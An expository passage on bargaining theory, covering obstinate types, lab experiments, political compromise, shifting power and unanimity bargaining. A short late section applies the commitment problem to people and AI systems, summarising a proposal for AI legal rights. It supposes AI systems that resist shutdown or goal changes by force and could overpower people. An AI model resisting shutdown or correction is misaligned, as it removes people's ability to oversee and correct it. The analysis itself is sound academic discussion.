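If agents can choose which obstinate type to imitate, the greedy side's disadvantage moves demands towards the middle. When obstinate types are rarer, reputations take longer to build, so even a small difference in speed matters more. In the third row of the table, if the share of obstinate types, z, falls from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, the impatient agent concedes immediately 99 per cent of the time instead of 90 per cent.

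Abreu and Gul prove that delay and waste disappear as obstinate types become rare, as long as such types exist for a wide range of demands and neither agent is vastly more likely to be obstinate than the other. Agent 1's share approaches r2/(r1 + r2), where r1 and r2 are the two agents' discount rates, so equally patient agents reach the midpoint. With discount factors of 0.95 and 0.9, agent 1 gets 0.673, which is also the limit in Rubinstein's model as the time between offers approaches zero.

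The two theories give this number for different reasons. In Rubinstein's model, the result also depends on how long each agent takes to reply to an offer, even when both reply almost instantly. In Abreu and Gul's model, such details don't matter as long as both sides can make offers frequently.

The result depends on there being moderate obstinate types to imitate. If the only obstinate demand is 0.75 and the agents are exactly alike, half of the surplus is lost however rare the obstinate types are. If some types demand 0.6, identical agents imitate those when obstinacy is rare, and the loss falls to a fifth. Abreu and Gul also show that the loss persists only in an exact tie. When obstinate types are rare enough, a slight difference in patience settles the matter almost at once, though it would settle little if 1 per cent of agents were obstinate.

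### Why a small concession gives everything away

In the war of attrition, an agent either insists or gives in completely. Lowering its demand slightly, say from 0.75 to 0.7, would reveal that it is rational, because an obstinate type never does that. Its opponent might still be obstinate and would have good reason to refuse, since each refusal makes it look more obstinate and brings a better offer. A rational agent that foresees this gives in right away.

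Economists call a close relative of this argument the Coase conjecture, after Ronald Coase, who applied it to a seller that keeps cutting its price for buyers who wait. The argument can fail if obstinate types are less rigid than they look. Abreu and Gul describe a type that demands α but would accept slightly more than 80 per cent of it. Its opponent may then have reason to try a partial concession.

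Fanning and Kloosterman (2017) tested the argument in *A simple experimental test of the Coase conjecture*, using people's own sense of fairness. Some people refuse any deal that gives them less money than the other side, and a proposer can't tell who they are. A purely selfish responder can therefore pretend to be one of them and hold out for a better offer.

They recruited 236 students at the University of Virginia, who divided 100 chips in pairs and met a new partner in each match. In one version, the proposer kept making offers until the responder accepted, and the chips lost 5 per cent of their value after each refusal. The other version was an ultimatum game with a single offer. In some sessions the chips were worth three times as much to the proposer, so an equal split of the money meant giving the responder 75 chips. These are the averages for those sessions over the last five matches:

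| | Repeated offers | Single offer |
|---|---|---|
| First offer to the responder (chips) | 69.7 | 55.3 |
| Responder's first minimum (chips) | 71.6 | 36.1 |
| Proposer's payoff | 72.0 | 99.8 |
| Responder's payoff | 70.7 | 46.6 |
| Share of the possible value realised | 95% | 80% |

With repeated offers, 97 per cent of the deals gave the responder between 70 and 80 chips. Responders gained by holding out, because proposers whose first offer had failed raised it by about 8 per cent on average, more than the 5 per cent lost by waiting. When the chips were worth the same to both, first offers were close to half in either version, but responders' minimums still rose from 28 chips to 46. The published article, *An experimental test of the Coase conjecture* (Fanning and Kloosterman, 2022), likewise concludes that behaviour closely matches the theory.

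Some responders probably followed a rule of thumb rather than this reasoning. With equal chip values, 57 per cent of first minimums in the repeated game were half or more, although a selfish responder should take 47.5 chips now rather than 50 a round later. The experiment also left out the contest that causes delay in Abreu and Gul's model, because only the proposer could make offers and only the responder could gain by seeming stubborn.

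### Stubbornness on both sides in the laboratory

In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested Abreu and Gul's model in the laboratory. Two bargainers each made a demand, and if the demands clashed, they repeatedly chose whether to insist or give in. Some bargainers were obstinate by design. As the theory predicts, some ordinary subjects copied the obstinate bargainers' demands. Others opened with demands that yielded to the obstinate bargainers.

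Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, let bargainers change their demands over time. In their experiment, 392 students in Oslo and Copenhagen took turns making offers over how to split a sum that shrank by 10 per cent each round. In half of the treatments, the students knew that they had a 25 per cent chance of facing a robot that demanded 70 per cent and never accepted less. In half of the treatments, either side could also leave, which gave each side a third of the sum.

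Without robots or obstinate people, the first proposer should ask for about 53 per cent. When there were robots and the students could not leave, 45 per cent of the students' opening demands were for exactly 70 per cent. When the students could leave, that share fell to 13 per cent.

In Rubinstein's model, an outside option this small would change nothing. It matters when robots are present, because a demand for 70 per cent leaves the other side only 30 per cent, less than it can get by leaving. A bargainer therefore has no reason to imitate a robot, since doing so gets it a third instead of about half.

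Without robots, only 10 or 11 per cent of opening demands were above two thirds, whether or not the students could leave. Heggedal and colleagues estimate that between 10 and 13 per cent of people are naturally obstinate, since such demands persisted in later games although responders routinely rejected them. That many obstinate people should have been enough to lead others to imitate them. But nobody had told the students how many there were or what they would insist on, and Heggedal and colleagues suspect that the students never settled on a common idea of what an obstinate bargainer demands. Negotiators outside the laboratory are rarely told this either, so the long standoffs in the simple model may be less common than its assumptions suggest.

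The right to leave made agreements quicker, but it didn't make the bargainers better off overall. Responders walked out immediately in 18 per cent of matches between humans when robots were also in play, and in 16 per cent when there were no robots. Some gave up money to avoid an unequal deal, and their walkouts cancelled the savings from faster agreement.

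## Repeated dealings, precedent and shifting power

In most of the models so far, the interaction ends with an agreement. But political parties, governments and business partners usually have to deal with each other again, and the side that is weak this year may be strong the next. These conditions can make a compromise hold without an outside enforcer. They can also give one side a reason to fight before it loses power.

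### Keeping to the middle while in power

Suppose that in every period an independent random draw gives one of the two agents the power to set the policy x alone. The agents agree that whoever holds power will choose the midpoint, which is worth t to each. If either breaks the deal, each will impose its favourite extreme whenever it holds power from then on.

An agent in power that breaks the deal gets 1 in this period. Afterwards it gets 1 when it holds power and 0 when it doesn't, which averages p, its chance of holding power. The breach is therefore worth (1−δ) + δp, and the agent keeps to the midpoint if

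t ≥ 1 − δ(1−p).

The condition has to hold for both agents, each with its own p. It is harder to meet for the agent that is more often in power, because that agent loses less when the deal ends. The table gives the lowest discount factor at which that agent keeps to the midpoint.

| Exponent a | Value of the midpoint (t) | p = 0.5 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.841 | 0.318 | 0.398 | 0.530 |
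| 0.5 | 0.707 | 0.586 | 0.732 | 0.976 |
| 0.75 | 0.595 | 0.811 | none | none |
| 1 | 0.5 | none | none | none |

With a = 0.5, no amount of patience is enough once p is above 0.707, because the agent then does better on average from the struggle than from the midpoint.

With linear utilities, no compromise holds, including the even one. By ignoring every deal, the agent in power can secure 1 − δ(1−p) and the other agent can secure δ(1−p). These add up to 1, which is also the two agents' combined utility from any policy, so a compromise can't give one agent more than this without giving the other less. Agents have a reason to give up the extremes only if they dislike swinging between them.

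The compromise also fails if both agents know which period will be the last. Whoever holds power in that period will impose its extreme, so whoever holds power in the period before has no future compromise to protect and will do the same. This reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first.

### Parties and voters

Alberto Alesina's *Credibility and Policy Convergence in a Two-Party System with Rational Voters* (1988) applied this logic to elections. A party gains votes by promising a moderate policy, but once in office it has no reason to keep its word, so voters who understand this ignore such promises. Repeated elections can make them believable. In an earlier article, *Macroeconomic Policy in a Two-party System as a Repeated Game*, Alesina looked at two parties with different aims for inflation and unemployment. If each follows its own policy in office, the economy swings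 with the elections. Repeated dealings between the parties can reduce or remove these swings.

Voters can also enforce a compromise. *Political Compromise*, a lecture at MIT (Acemoglu, 2017), describes a related model in which two parties stand on opposite sides of the policy that a majority prefers to any other. Party A's favourite policy is further from the majority's than party B's is, so if each party carried out its favourite, B would win every election. But voters can offer to keep electing A as long as it carries out the majority's policy, and to switch to B forever if it doesn't.

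Suppose A's favourite lies 0.6 from the majority's policy and B's lies 0.4 from it on the other side, and each party's loss is the square of its distance from the policy in force. If A values its own favourite at 1 and B's at 0, the majority's policy is worth 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 to it. After a breach A never returns to office, so p = 0 and the condition above becomes t ≥ 1 − δ, which means A keeps the bargain if δ is at least 0.36. If B's favourite were only 0.2 away, losing office would hurt A less, and A would need a δ of at least 0.5625. Acemoglu concludes that greater disagreement between the parties can help the voters.

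### When one side is usually stronger

The midpoint may fail where another compromise would hold. With a = 0.5, a fixed policy x satisfies both agents if √x is at least 1 − δ(1−p) and √(1−x) is at least 1 − δp, where p is agent 1's chance of holding power. With δ = 0.9, these are the policies that hold:

| Agent 1's chance of power | Lowest x that holds | Highest x that holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.303 | 0.698 |
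| 0.6 | 0.410 | 0.788 |
| 0.7 | 0.533 | 0.863 |
| 0.8 | 0.672 | 0.922 |
| 0.9 | 0.828 | 0.964 |

At p = 0.7 the midpoint is already too low for agent 1, though agent 2 would keep it. So a much weaker agent that insists on an even split will lose the compromise. If it accepts a worse policy, the compromise can hold even if neither agent is very patient. At p = 0.8, for example, x = 0.76 holds for any δ of about 0.64 or more.

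In these examples, power changes hands but each agent's strength stays constant. Dixit and colleagues let strength vary, so a party may hold power securely in one period and barely keep it in the next. In the published version, *The dynamics of political compromise* (2000), they find that a party's share depends on both its present strength and whether it was stronger earlier in the same spell in power.

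For example, suppose agent 1 needs a policy of at least 0.6 when it is strong and at least 0.5 when it is barely in power, while agent 2 needs at most 0.4 and 0.5 in the same situations. Agent 1 takes over with a narrow lead, and the policy is 0.5. When agent 1 grows stronger, the policy rises to 0.6. If agent 1 then weakens but stays in power, the policy doesn't have to fall, and agents with diminishing returns prefer to avoid unnecessary changes. The policy therefore stays at 0.6 until agent 2 takes over. Under the same deal, two governments with equally narrow majorities can be entitled to different shares because one of them was stronger earlier.

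Dixit and colleagues also find that supermajority rules, which are meant to restrain whoever is in power, can reduce compromise. The midpoint example suggests how. Suppose a constitution keeps x between 0.2 and 0.8. With a = 0.5, an agent in power gets 0.894 instead of 1 by breaking the deal, which makes a breach less tempting. But the agent out of power gets 0.447, so the struggle is worth 0.671 on average instead of 0.5, and the threat of it loses most of its deterrent effect. With equal chances of power, the lowest δ that sustains the midpoint rises from 0.586 to 0.838. Impatient agents may still be better off with the rule, because it makes the outcome less extreme when they fail to compromise.

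### How often power should change hands

A ruler who expects to stay seems likely to behave better. The economist Mancur Olson compared rulers to bandits. A roving bandit takes everything, while one who stays has a reason to leave people enough to keep producing.

Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski (2011), in *Power fluctuations and political economy*, reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, several groups produce goods, and the group in power divides the goods. Acemoglu et al. prove that the set of ideal divisions that can sustain themselves shrinks as power becomes more persistent. Olson's argument assumes that nobody can reward or punish a group once it has left power. If others can, a long hold on power mainly raises what a group gains from breaking the deal.

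The midpoint example gives the same answer. Let whoever holds power keep it in the next period with probability ρ. A breach is then worth

(1 − δρ)/(1 + δ − 2δρ).

With δ = 0.9, this is 0.526 if power changes hands every period, 0.55 if the holder has a 50% chance of keeping power each period, 0.679 if the chance is 90%, and 0.763 if it is 95%. The midpoint is worth 0.707 when a = 0.5, so it is stable for any ρ up to about 0.92.

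Persistent power can even hurt the group that holds it now. Acemoglu and colleagues note that when power changes hands, the new rulers will also expect to rule for a long time, so they will demand a larger transfer for keeping to a deal. Acemoglu also points out that long-lived dictators such as Mobutu in Zaire and the Duvaliers in Haiti were among the most kleptocratic. That counts against Olson's claim, but it doesn't show that turnover would have produced a compromise in those countries.

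In *Political Competition and the Limits of Political Compromise*, parties that alternate in office can agree to limit excessive spending, and stronger competition between them helps sustain the agreement. But if governments can issue debt, and so spend their successors' money, strong competition can make the agreement unsustainable.

### Would anyone carry out the punishment?

An endless struggle over the policy is a punishment that both agents would rather cancel, like the endless mutual cheating in Farrell and Maskin's prisoner's dilemma. With equal chances of power and a = 0.5, the struggle is worth 0.5 to each agent, while a return to the midpoint is worth 0.707. Acemoglu's voters are also tempted to cancel a punishment. Once party A has broken its word, they are supposed to accept party B's favourite policy, but most of them would rather give A another chance if it went back to the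 policy they prefer.

The remedy is again a punishment that the injured side wants to carry out. If agent 1 breaks the deal, agent 2 imposes x = 0 whenever it holds power, until agent 1 holds power and sets the midpoint despite the temptation to impose its own extreme. Both then return to the compromise.

With δ = 0.9, the punishment is worth 0.643 to agent 1 and 0.734 to agent 2. Agent 2 would lose by pardoning the breach, since the compromise is worth only 0.707 to it. For agent 1, the breach is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.643 = 0.679, which is less than it gets from the compromise. Agent 1 faces the same choice when it regains power during the punishment, so it makes amends at the first opportunity.

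In general, this punishment is worth pt/(1 − δ(1−p)) to the offender. Substituting this value into the comparison between keeping and breaking the deal gives t ≥ 1 − δ(1−p) again, so the agents need no more patience for this punishment than for the endless struggle.

The agents could still agree to replace the punishment with a milder fixed policy of x = 0.461, which would give both of them slightly more because it avoids the swings. If agent 1 could count on that replacement, a breach would be worth 0.711 to it, and it would break the deal. So the punishment would hold up against a proposal to return to the old compromise, but not against a proposal to adopt this milder policy.

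### When today's deal is tomorrow's starting point

So far only one agent has been able to act at a time. Ellingsen and Miettinen found that if both can bind themselves to demands, a single round with small commitment costs tends to end in conflict or in one side taking everything. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) examines what happens when the agents play that round repeatedly.

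In each period the agents divide a new pie, and each either stays flexible or binds itself, at a small cost c, to a demand for between half and all of it. Clashing demands destroy only that period's pie. If both agents stay flexible, they divide the pie according to the status quo instead of evenly. The agents have diminishing returns, so an even split gives the highest total payoff. Pei considers only strategies that depend on the current status quo and not on past actions.

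If the status quo changes for reasons unrelated to what the agents do, their choices today have no effect on tomorrow, and each period is a separate one-round game. Ellingsen and Miettinen's argument implies that the only binding demands in such a game are for the whole pie. With a = 0.5, c = 0.01 and an even status quo, there is an equilibrium in which each agent demands everything 97 per cent of the time and gets an average payoff of 0.024. The agents' payoffs do not add up to more than 1 in any equilibrium, although an even split would give them 1.414 in total.

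If the status quo is the last division the agents carried out, an agent that gives way once sets a precedent. This gives each agent a new reason to bind itself to half, because a binding demand for half blocks the other side from taking everything and setting a new precedent. Precedent also seems to make compromise harder, since a successful demand for everything brings benefits for years.

Pei proves that there are equilibria in which patient agents with low commitment costs demand exactly half in almost all periods. In these equilibria, each agent chooses at random among three actions. With δ = 0.99, a = 0.5 and c = 0.01, his equations give these probabilities while the status quo is even:

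| Action | Probability |
|---|---|
| Bind oneself to half | 97.6% |
| Stay flexible | 2.4% |
| Bind oneself to everything | 0.0145% |

All three are necessary. If both agents always bound themselves to half, either could keep the 0.01 by staying flexible, because the other's demand would still leave it half. The small chance that the opponent demands everything prevents this. That happens only about once in 7,000 periods, but a flexible agent would then lose its half for that period and, because of the precedent, everything it could expect later. Avoiding that risk is just worth giving up 0.01.

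The risk that the opponent is committed deters agents from demanding everything. An agent that does so almost always meets a binding demand for half, and both lose the pie for that period. In the 2.4 per cent of cases where the opponent is flexible, the agent demanding everything gets the whole pie and the favourable precedent. At that percentage, the expected gain from demanding everything equals the expected loss. If agents stayed flexible more often, everyone would demand everything.

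When an agent succeeds, the even split ends permanently. That agent keeps demanding everything, the other almost always gives way, and their expected payoffs are 0.99 and 0 respectively. The chance of this is about seven in a million per period.

That harsh outcome also makes the equilibrium renegotiation-proof. A simpler way to deter greed would be to have the agents fight whenever the status quo becomes too uneven, but then both would want to call off the fight. Here the winner has nearly the whole pie and almost nothing is wasted, so no new deal could make both better off. Pei's version of renegotiation-proofness holds in the limit, as δ approaches 1 and c approaches 0. It also allows renegotiation only at the start of a period, before the agents bind themselves.

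The theorem doesn't establish that agents will find such an equilibrium. Other equilibria exist, including ones with the wasteful fights just described. The same status quo can also lead to opposite results, depending on what the agents expect. In one equilibrium Pei constructs, the agents start from an even split, and if agent 1 somehow obtains 70 per cent, it goes on to take everything. In another, agent 1 starts with 70 per cent, but the agents move to an even split and mostly stay there. The agents have to share an understanding of which divisions count as a fair starting point and which as a surrender.

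### Other rules for changing the status quo

In most earlier models with a moving status quo, a committee votes on proposals, and if it rejects one, last period's division applies again. Disagreement doesn't shrink the pie, so it can't deter greedy demands as it does in Pei's model.

Without that deterrent, the proposer may take everything. Pei reports that Kalandrakis found such an equilibrium for three players in 2004. *Majority Rule Dynamics with Endogenous Status Quo* (Kalandrakis 2007) extended the result to committees in general. The proposer gets the whole dollar in every period after the first two, regardless of how patient the members are or how the dollar was initially divided. Once one of three members has everything, the other two have nothing to lose, so whichever of them proposes next can claim the whole dollar with the other's support.

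Bowen and Zahran (2009), in *On Dynamic Compromise*, found an equilibrium in which the members do share, but only if they are neither too impatient nor too patient and the starting division isn't too unequal. They show that this compromise can last only if very unequal divisions might set off a spiral towards no compromise. As in Pei's model, fear of the alternative sustains it, but Pei's result has no upper limit on patience.

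*Fully Absorbing Dynamic Compromise* (Richter, 2014) removed that upper limit by allowing proposals that leave part of the dollar undivided. Patient members can then reach an equal division from any starting point and stay there. The result holds for different majority requirements, though not for unanimity. But Pei objects that the equilibrium depends on wasting money at some unequal divisions, and that the members would jointly prefer not to waste it.

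A veto moves the outcome towards what its holder wants, because the holder can accept every change in its favour and block every change against it. In Nunnari's *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power*, the division eventually comes arbitrarily close to giving the veto holder everything, however patient the other members are.

Rivals can also move closer together when policies stay in force. *Two Party Competition with Persistant Policies* models two ideological parties that alternate in government. They start far apart and gradually move towards each other, but never become indistinguishable.

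### Does giving way invite further demands?

In Pei's model, a concession is dangerous because it changes the status quo, but people often fear instead that conceding will make them look weak. *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay, 2013) quotes Pericles warning the Athenians that if they gave in, "you will immediately be confronted with some greater demand."

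They test this fear in a standard model of an international crisis. Country 1 demands a share of a disputed resource, and country 2 accepts or goes to war. Country 1 would win with probability p, and war would cost the two countries c1 and c2. If country 1 knows these costs, it demands p + c2, the most that country 2 will concede, and there is no war.

Now suppose only country 2 knows whether its cost of war, c2, is 0.2 or 0.05. Let p = 0.5 and c1 = 0.1. Country 1 can demand 0.55, which country 2 will accept in either case, or 0.7, which it will accept only if its cost is high. If the chance of a high cost is above one half, country 1 demands 0.7 and risks war.

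When country 2 accepts, it reveals that war would cost it a lot. In Fey and colleagues' model, country 1 can then withdraw its offer and ask for more. Country 1 doesn't, because it had set its demand at 0.7, the most that an opponent with high war costs would concede. Reopening the talks would only cause delay.

A tenant who agrees to a high rent reveals how much the flat is worth to them, so the landlord can charge more next year. Fey and colleagues explain that in trade the hidden information concerns the value of the deal, while in a crisis it usually concerns the cost of fighting. A concession that reveals a high cost of fighting doesn't by itself weaken the side that makes it.

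Their result assumes that each country's chance of winning stays the same. If those chances change, an agreement can break down even between countries that know everything about each other.

### Fighting before it is too late

A compromise can last when power passes back and forth, because whoever is out of power expects to regain it. A lasting shift in power toward one side removes that expectation. Fearon and Powell both explain how such a shift can cause a war that neither side wants.

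Suppose two agents with linear utility divide a pie in every period, and either can start a fight that settles the division forever. Agent 1 would win with probability p1 if they fought now, but only with probability p2 from the next period on. A fight would reduce agent 1's payoff by a share c1 of each period's pie and agent 2's by a share c2.

Fighting now is worth p1 − c1 to agent 1. To prevent it, agent 2 can hand over at most the whole pie in this period. Later, agent 2 will be stronger and could get 1 − p2 − c2 by fighting, so it will never leave agent 1 more than p2 + c2. Even with the most generous terms, peace can't be worth more to agent 1 than (1−δ) + δ(p2 + c2). It therefore fights now if

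p1 − c1 > (1−δ) + δ(p2 + c2).

Let δ = 0.9, let both costs be 0.05, and let agent 1's present chance of winning be 0.8. Fighting is then worth 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75 to agent 1. If its chance is about to fall to 0.4, peace is worth at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.505, so it fights. If its chance will fall only to 0.7, peace can be worth as much as 0.775, so it need not fight. Agent 1 fights if its chance is about to fall below roughly 0.67.

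The fight wastes a tenth of the pie in every period. Both agents would prefer a deal in which agent 1 gets the whole pie now and 73 per cent of it afterwards. The deal is worth 0.757 to agent 1 and 0.243 to agent 2, compared with 0.75 and 0.15 from fighting. But next period agent 2 could get 0.55 by fighting, and the deal would leave it only 0.27. Agent 2 would then break the deal, and agent 1 knows this. The agents fight even though both are reasonable and fully informed, because agent 2 has no way to commit now to keeping the deal once it is stronger.

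A fight is unavoidable when the condition holds, but it can also happen in milder cases. If agent 1 expected only a share of p2 in later periods, rather than the most agent 2 would be willing to give, even the fall to 0.7 would make peace worth only 0.73 to agent 1, who would fight.

The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. Suppose agent 1's chance of winning drops from 0.8 to 0.4 in four steps of 0.1, one per period. Backward induction shows that agent 1 fights at the outset, even with the most generous terms at every step. If the same decline takes eight steps of 0.05, peace can be worth 0.761 to agent 1, and it has no need to fight. A slower decline gives agent 2 more periods in which to make concessions while agent 1 is still strong enough to enforce the bargain.

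The deal itself may shift power, for example if the disputed territory contains a strategic hill. Legislators face a version of this problem when a policy will affect the next election. In Ortner's *Legislative Bargaining with Changing Political Power*, two parties always reach a compromise if the election is far enough away. As it gets closer, they may delay for a long time, even though agreeing immediately would be efficient.

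In the model by Bowen and colleagues, a player learns about her power by trying to force a policy through. Difficult issues can lead to more compromise, because the players would rather not find out who is stronger.

### People and AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) apply the commitment problem to people and AI systems with human-level abilities. They expect such systems to pursue goals that people don't want by default. Each side then has reason to fear the other, because people could shut the systems down or change their goals, and the systems could try to prevent this by force.

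The situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma in which cheating means trying to disempower the other side. A promise not to attack doesn't help if nobody can enforce it. Salib and Goldstein argue that existing law makes the danger worse, because an AI system that can't own anything or make contracts has little to lose from a conflict.

Salib and Goldstein's remedy is to give AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as corporations already can. They expect this to lead to many small, mutually beneficial exchanges over a long time, so that neither side would want to attack and lose the later ones. They compare this to the way trade is thought to promote peace between countries. They propose these rights for the sake of human safety, not the welfare of the AI systems.

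The forum post *Consider granting AIs freedom* discusses the proposal as an alternative to keeping AI systems under ever tighter control. The post is sympathetic to the idea but concedes that giving systems legal rights because they show signs of misalignment looks risky and would probably be very unpopular.

A more basic difficulty is that AI systems may keep getting stronger. People would then be in the position of agent 1, whose chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Without trade, fighting was worth 0.75 to agent 1 and peace at most 0.505. If trade adds a fixed amount to agent 1's payoff in every period of peace and changes nothing else, that amount must be at least 0.245, about a quarter of everything in dispute, to prevent the fight. That may be realistic if the gains from trade are as large as Salib and Goldstein expect. But if AI systems can soon do without human partners, so that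 trade lasts only one period, it would have to add 2.45, well over twice the value of everything in dispute.

Contract rights also depend on courts. A legislature can repeal the rights it grants, and an AI system that has become strong enough can ignore a judgment against it. The rights would constrain both sides most reliably while both still need the courts for other business.

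## Compromise among three or more agents

A deal between two agents lasts if neither gains by leaving it, but among three, any two may be able to make a new deal at the third's expense. An outcome is in the core if no group with the power to change it can make all its members better off by doing so. Under majority rule, any group of more than half the agents has that power, but under unanimity only all the agents together have it, so every efficient outcome is in the core.

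### A line and a dollar

Suppose a third agent joins agents 1 and 2 on the policy line. Its favourite policy is x = 0.4, and it likes a policy less the further it lies from 0.4 in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Under majority rule, 0.4 is in the core, because agents 2 and 3 vote against any higher policy and agents 1 and 3 vote against any lower one. No other policy is in the core, because a majority would replace it with 0.4. For example, agents 2 and 3 would replace 0.5. Duncan Black proved more generally in 1948 that, with an odd number of agents and single-peaked preferences, the median agent's favourite policy beats every other policy in a majority vote.

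The median policy need not be moderate. If agent 3's favourite were 0.9, the majority would choose 0.9, and if it were 1, agent 2's worst outcome would be stable. A lottery can also defeat the median policy. With a = 2, agents 1 and 2 both prefer a fair coin toss between the extremes to x = 0.4, so they can outvote agent 3. But if the toss selects agent 1's favourite, agents 2 and 3 can vote to return to 0.4, so the result will last only if the agents can make it binding.

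When three agents divide a dollar, the core is empty. Any two can improve on the equal division by taking everything, and no other division is safer. Some agent always has a positive share, and the other two can take it and split it between them. The agents can therefore go round in a circle:

- Agents 1 and 2 have 0.5 each.
- Agent 3 offers agent 2 a share of 0.6 and keeps 0.4.
- Agent 1 then offers agent 3 a share of 0.6 and keeps 0.4.
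- Agent 2 offers agent 1 an even split, which brings them back to the start.

On the line, agents 1 and 2 want to move the policy in opposite directions, so there is no alternative to the median policy that both prefer, whereas with the dollar, any two agents can both gain by taking from the third.

### More than one issue

Charles Plott showed in 1967 that a stable majority outcome is rare when a policy has more than one dimension. Roughly, an outcome is stable only if the agents who want to change it can be paired so that the two in each pair want to move it in exactly opposite directions. A small change in one agent's favourite policy usually makes this pairing impossible.

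Richard McKelvey went further in 1976. If agents judge policies by their distance from a favourite and no stable outcome exists, a chain of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other. Suppose there are two issues, on which positions can be any number, and three agents with favourites at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The table shows three votes, with each agent's distance from its favourite:

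| Policy | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.33, 0.33) | 0.467 | 0.747 | 0.747 | Starting point |
| (0.66, 0.66) | 0.933 | 0.742 | 0.742 | Agents 2 and 3 |
| (0.66, −0.65) | 0.926 | 0.734 | 1.777 | Agents 1 and 2 |
| (−0.65, −0.65) | 0.919 | 1.773 | 1.773 | Agents 1 and 3 |

Each change brings a majority closer to what it wants, but after three votes every agent is much worse off than at the start.

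McKelvey proved that such chains exist, but not that real committees follow them. Somebody has to propose these policies in this order, and the agents have to vote for each small gain without looking ahead. If agents 2 and 3 foresaw the last two votes, they would reject the first proposal. If the three agents instead voted on one issue at a time, they would settle at (0, 0), because the median position on each issue is 0. That outcome is stable under this procedure, but it is also agent 1's favourite. An empty core means that preferences and majority rule alone don't determine the outcome, but it doesn't imply endless change.

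### Buying a majority

David Baron and John Ferejohn's 1989 model of legislative bargaining adds a procedure to the division of a dollar. In each round, a randomly chosen agent proposes a division, and the others vote. If the proposal fails, a new round begins. The usual solution assumes that agents' behaviour doesn't depend on past rounds.

Suppose three agents have linear utility and a discount factor of 0.9. They are in identical positions and agree at once, so each expects 1/3 before the draw. An agent that votes no can therefore expect 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3, so it accepts any offer of at least 0.3.

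Under majority rule, the proposer needs one other vote, so it gives one agent 0.3, keeps 0.7 and leaves the third with nothing. Under unanimity, it has to give both of the others 0.3 and keeps 0.4. Before anyone knows who will propose, each agent's expected utility is 1/3 under either rule, as long as utility is linear.

Diminishing returns shift the comparison in favour of unanimity. With a = 0.5, the same reasoning gives shares of 0.845, 0.155 and 0 under majority rule, and 0.471, 0.265 and 0.265 under unanimity. Under majority rule, an agent accepts a smaller share for its vote because it might get nothing in the next round. Before the draw, majority rule is worth 0.438 to each agent and unanimity 0.572, close to the 0.577 from an equal division.

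### Adding binding refusals

Although unanimity so far looks like the better rule for compromise, it makes every agent's vote essential, which gives each agent a reason to commit in advance to refusing terms it would otherwise accept. For example, a country can join NATO only if every member consents, and in 2022 Turkey's president publicly objected to Finland and Sweden joining. Observers took this as an attempt to extract concessions.

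Miettinen and Vanberg (2025), in *Commitment and conflict in unanimity bargaining*, extend the two-sided commitment problem to larger groups. In the working-paper version, *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, each round of bargaining has four steps:

1. Each agent may commit to rejecting any share below a threshold of its choice.
2. Each commitment holds with probability ρ. Otherwise the agent has found a loophole and is free to accept less. Everyone sees which commitments have held.
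3. Chance picks a proposer, whose own commitment lapses.
4. The proposer offers a division and the others vote. If it fails, the next round begins with new commitments.

A loophole can appear when events undermine the argument behind a demand. For example, a country may insist that emissions cuts be proportional to emissions per person, then learn that its own emissions per person are higher than it thought.

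Under majority rule, no agent gains by committing to more than it could get without a commitment. For example, suppose δ = 0.9, ρ = 0.8, and all three agents demand 0.8. If both responders' commitments hold, the proposer would rather wait than keep only 0.2. A responder that demanded 0.7 instead would get 0.7 in that case and lose nothing in the other cases.

More moderate demands fail because the agents undercut each other. Suppose all demand 0.4 and both responders' commitments hold. The proposer needs only one of them, so each responder has an even chance of being chosen and expects 0.2. A responder that demanded 0.39 instead would certainly be chosen. Responders have the same incentive to undercut at every demand above 0.3, the value of waiting. The outcome is therefore the same as in Baron and Ferejohn's model, and the agents agree in the first round.

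Under unanimity, the proposer needs both responders, so neither gains by being slightly cheaper. There is always an equilibrium with extreme demands. With δ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.8, each agent demands about 0.491, and one of three things happens:

- Both responders' commitments hold (64 per cent of rounds). Together they demand 0.981, and the proposer would rather wait, because waiting is worth about 0.255 to it. There is no deal.
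- One holds (32 per cent). The committed responder gets 0.491, and the other two agents get 0.255 each.
- Neither holds (4 per cent). The proposer keeps 0.491 and gives the responders 0.255 each.

To get a deal when the other responder is also committed, an agent would have to lower its demand to about 0.255, which is no more than it gets by waiting. A demand above 0.491 would fail even if the other responder were free. So no agent wants to change its demand. The agents take 2.8 rounds on average to reach a deal and lose 15 per cent of the dollar's value through delay.

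A more peaceful equilibrium also exists if commitments are reliable enough. Each agent demands 0.35, so two committed responders still leave the proposer with 0.3, and the deal goes through at once. An agent who demands 0.40 instead gains 0.05 if the other responder has a loophole. If the other responder has none, the deal fails and the agent gets 0.3 by waiting, a loss of 0.05. The higher demand is worthwhile only if a loophole is more likely than not, so this equilibrium exists when ρ is at least 1/2.

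### More agents, longer delay

When n agents must agree unanimously, immediate agreement is an equilibrium only if ρ^(n−2) is at least 1/2, where ρ is the probability that an agent's commitment holds. Each additional agent makes it more likely that somebody will have a loophole, which makes a greedier demand more attractive. The condition doesn't depend on how patient the agents are. If commitments hold 80 per cent of the time, at most five agents can agree immediately, and if they hold 90 per cent of the time, at most eight can.

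Larger groups have to wait for some commitments to fail. The table again uses ρ = 0.8 and δ = 0.9, and compares the best and worst equilibria in which all agents make the same demand. The percentages are the share of the dollar's value that remains after delay.

| Agents | Best case: average rounds | Value left | Worst case: average rounds | Value left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 100% | 2.8 | 85% |
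| 5 | 1 | 100% | 37 | 22% |
| 6 | 1.5 | 95% | 149 | 6% |
| 8 | 6.8 | 63% | about 2,700 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 51 | 17% | about 53,000 | 0.02% |

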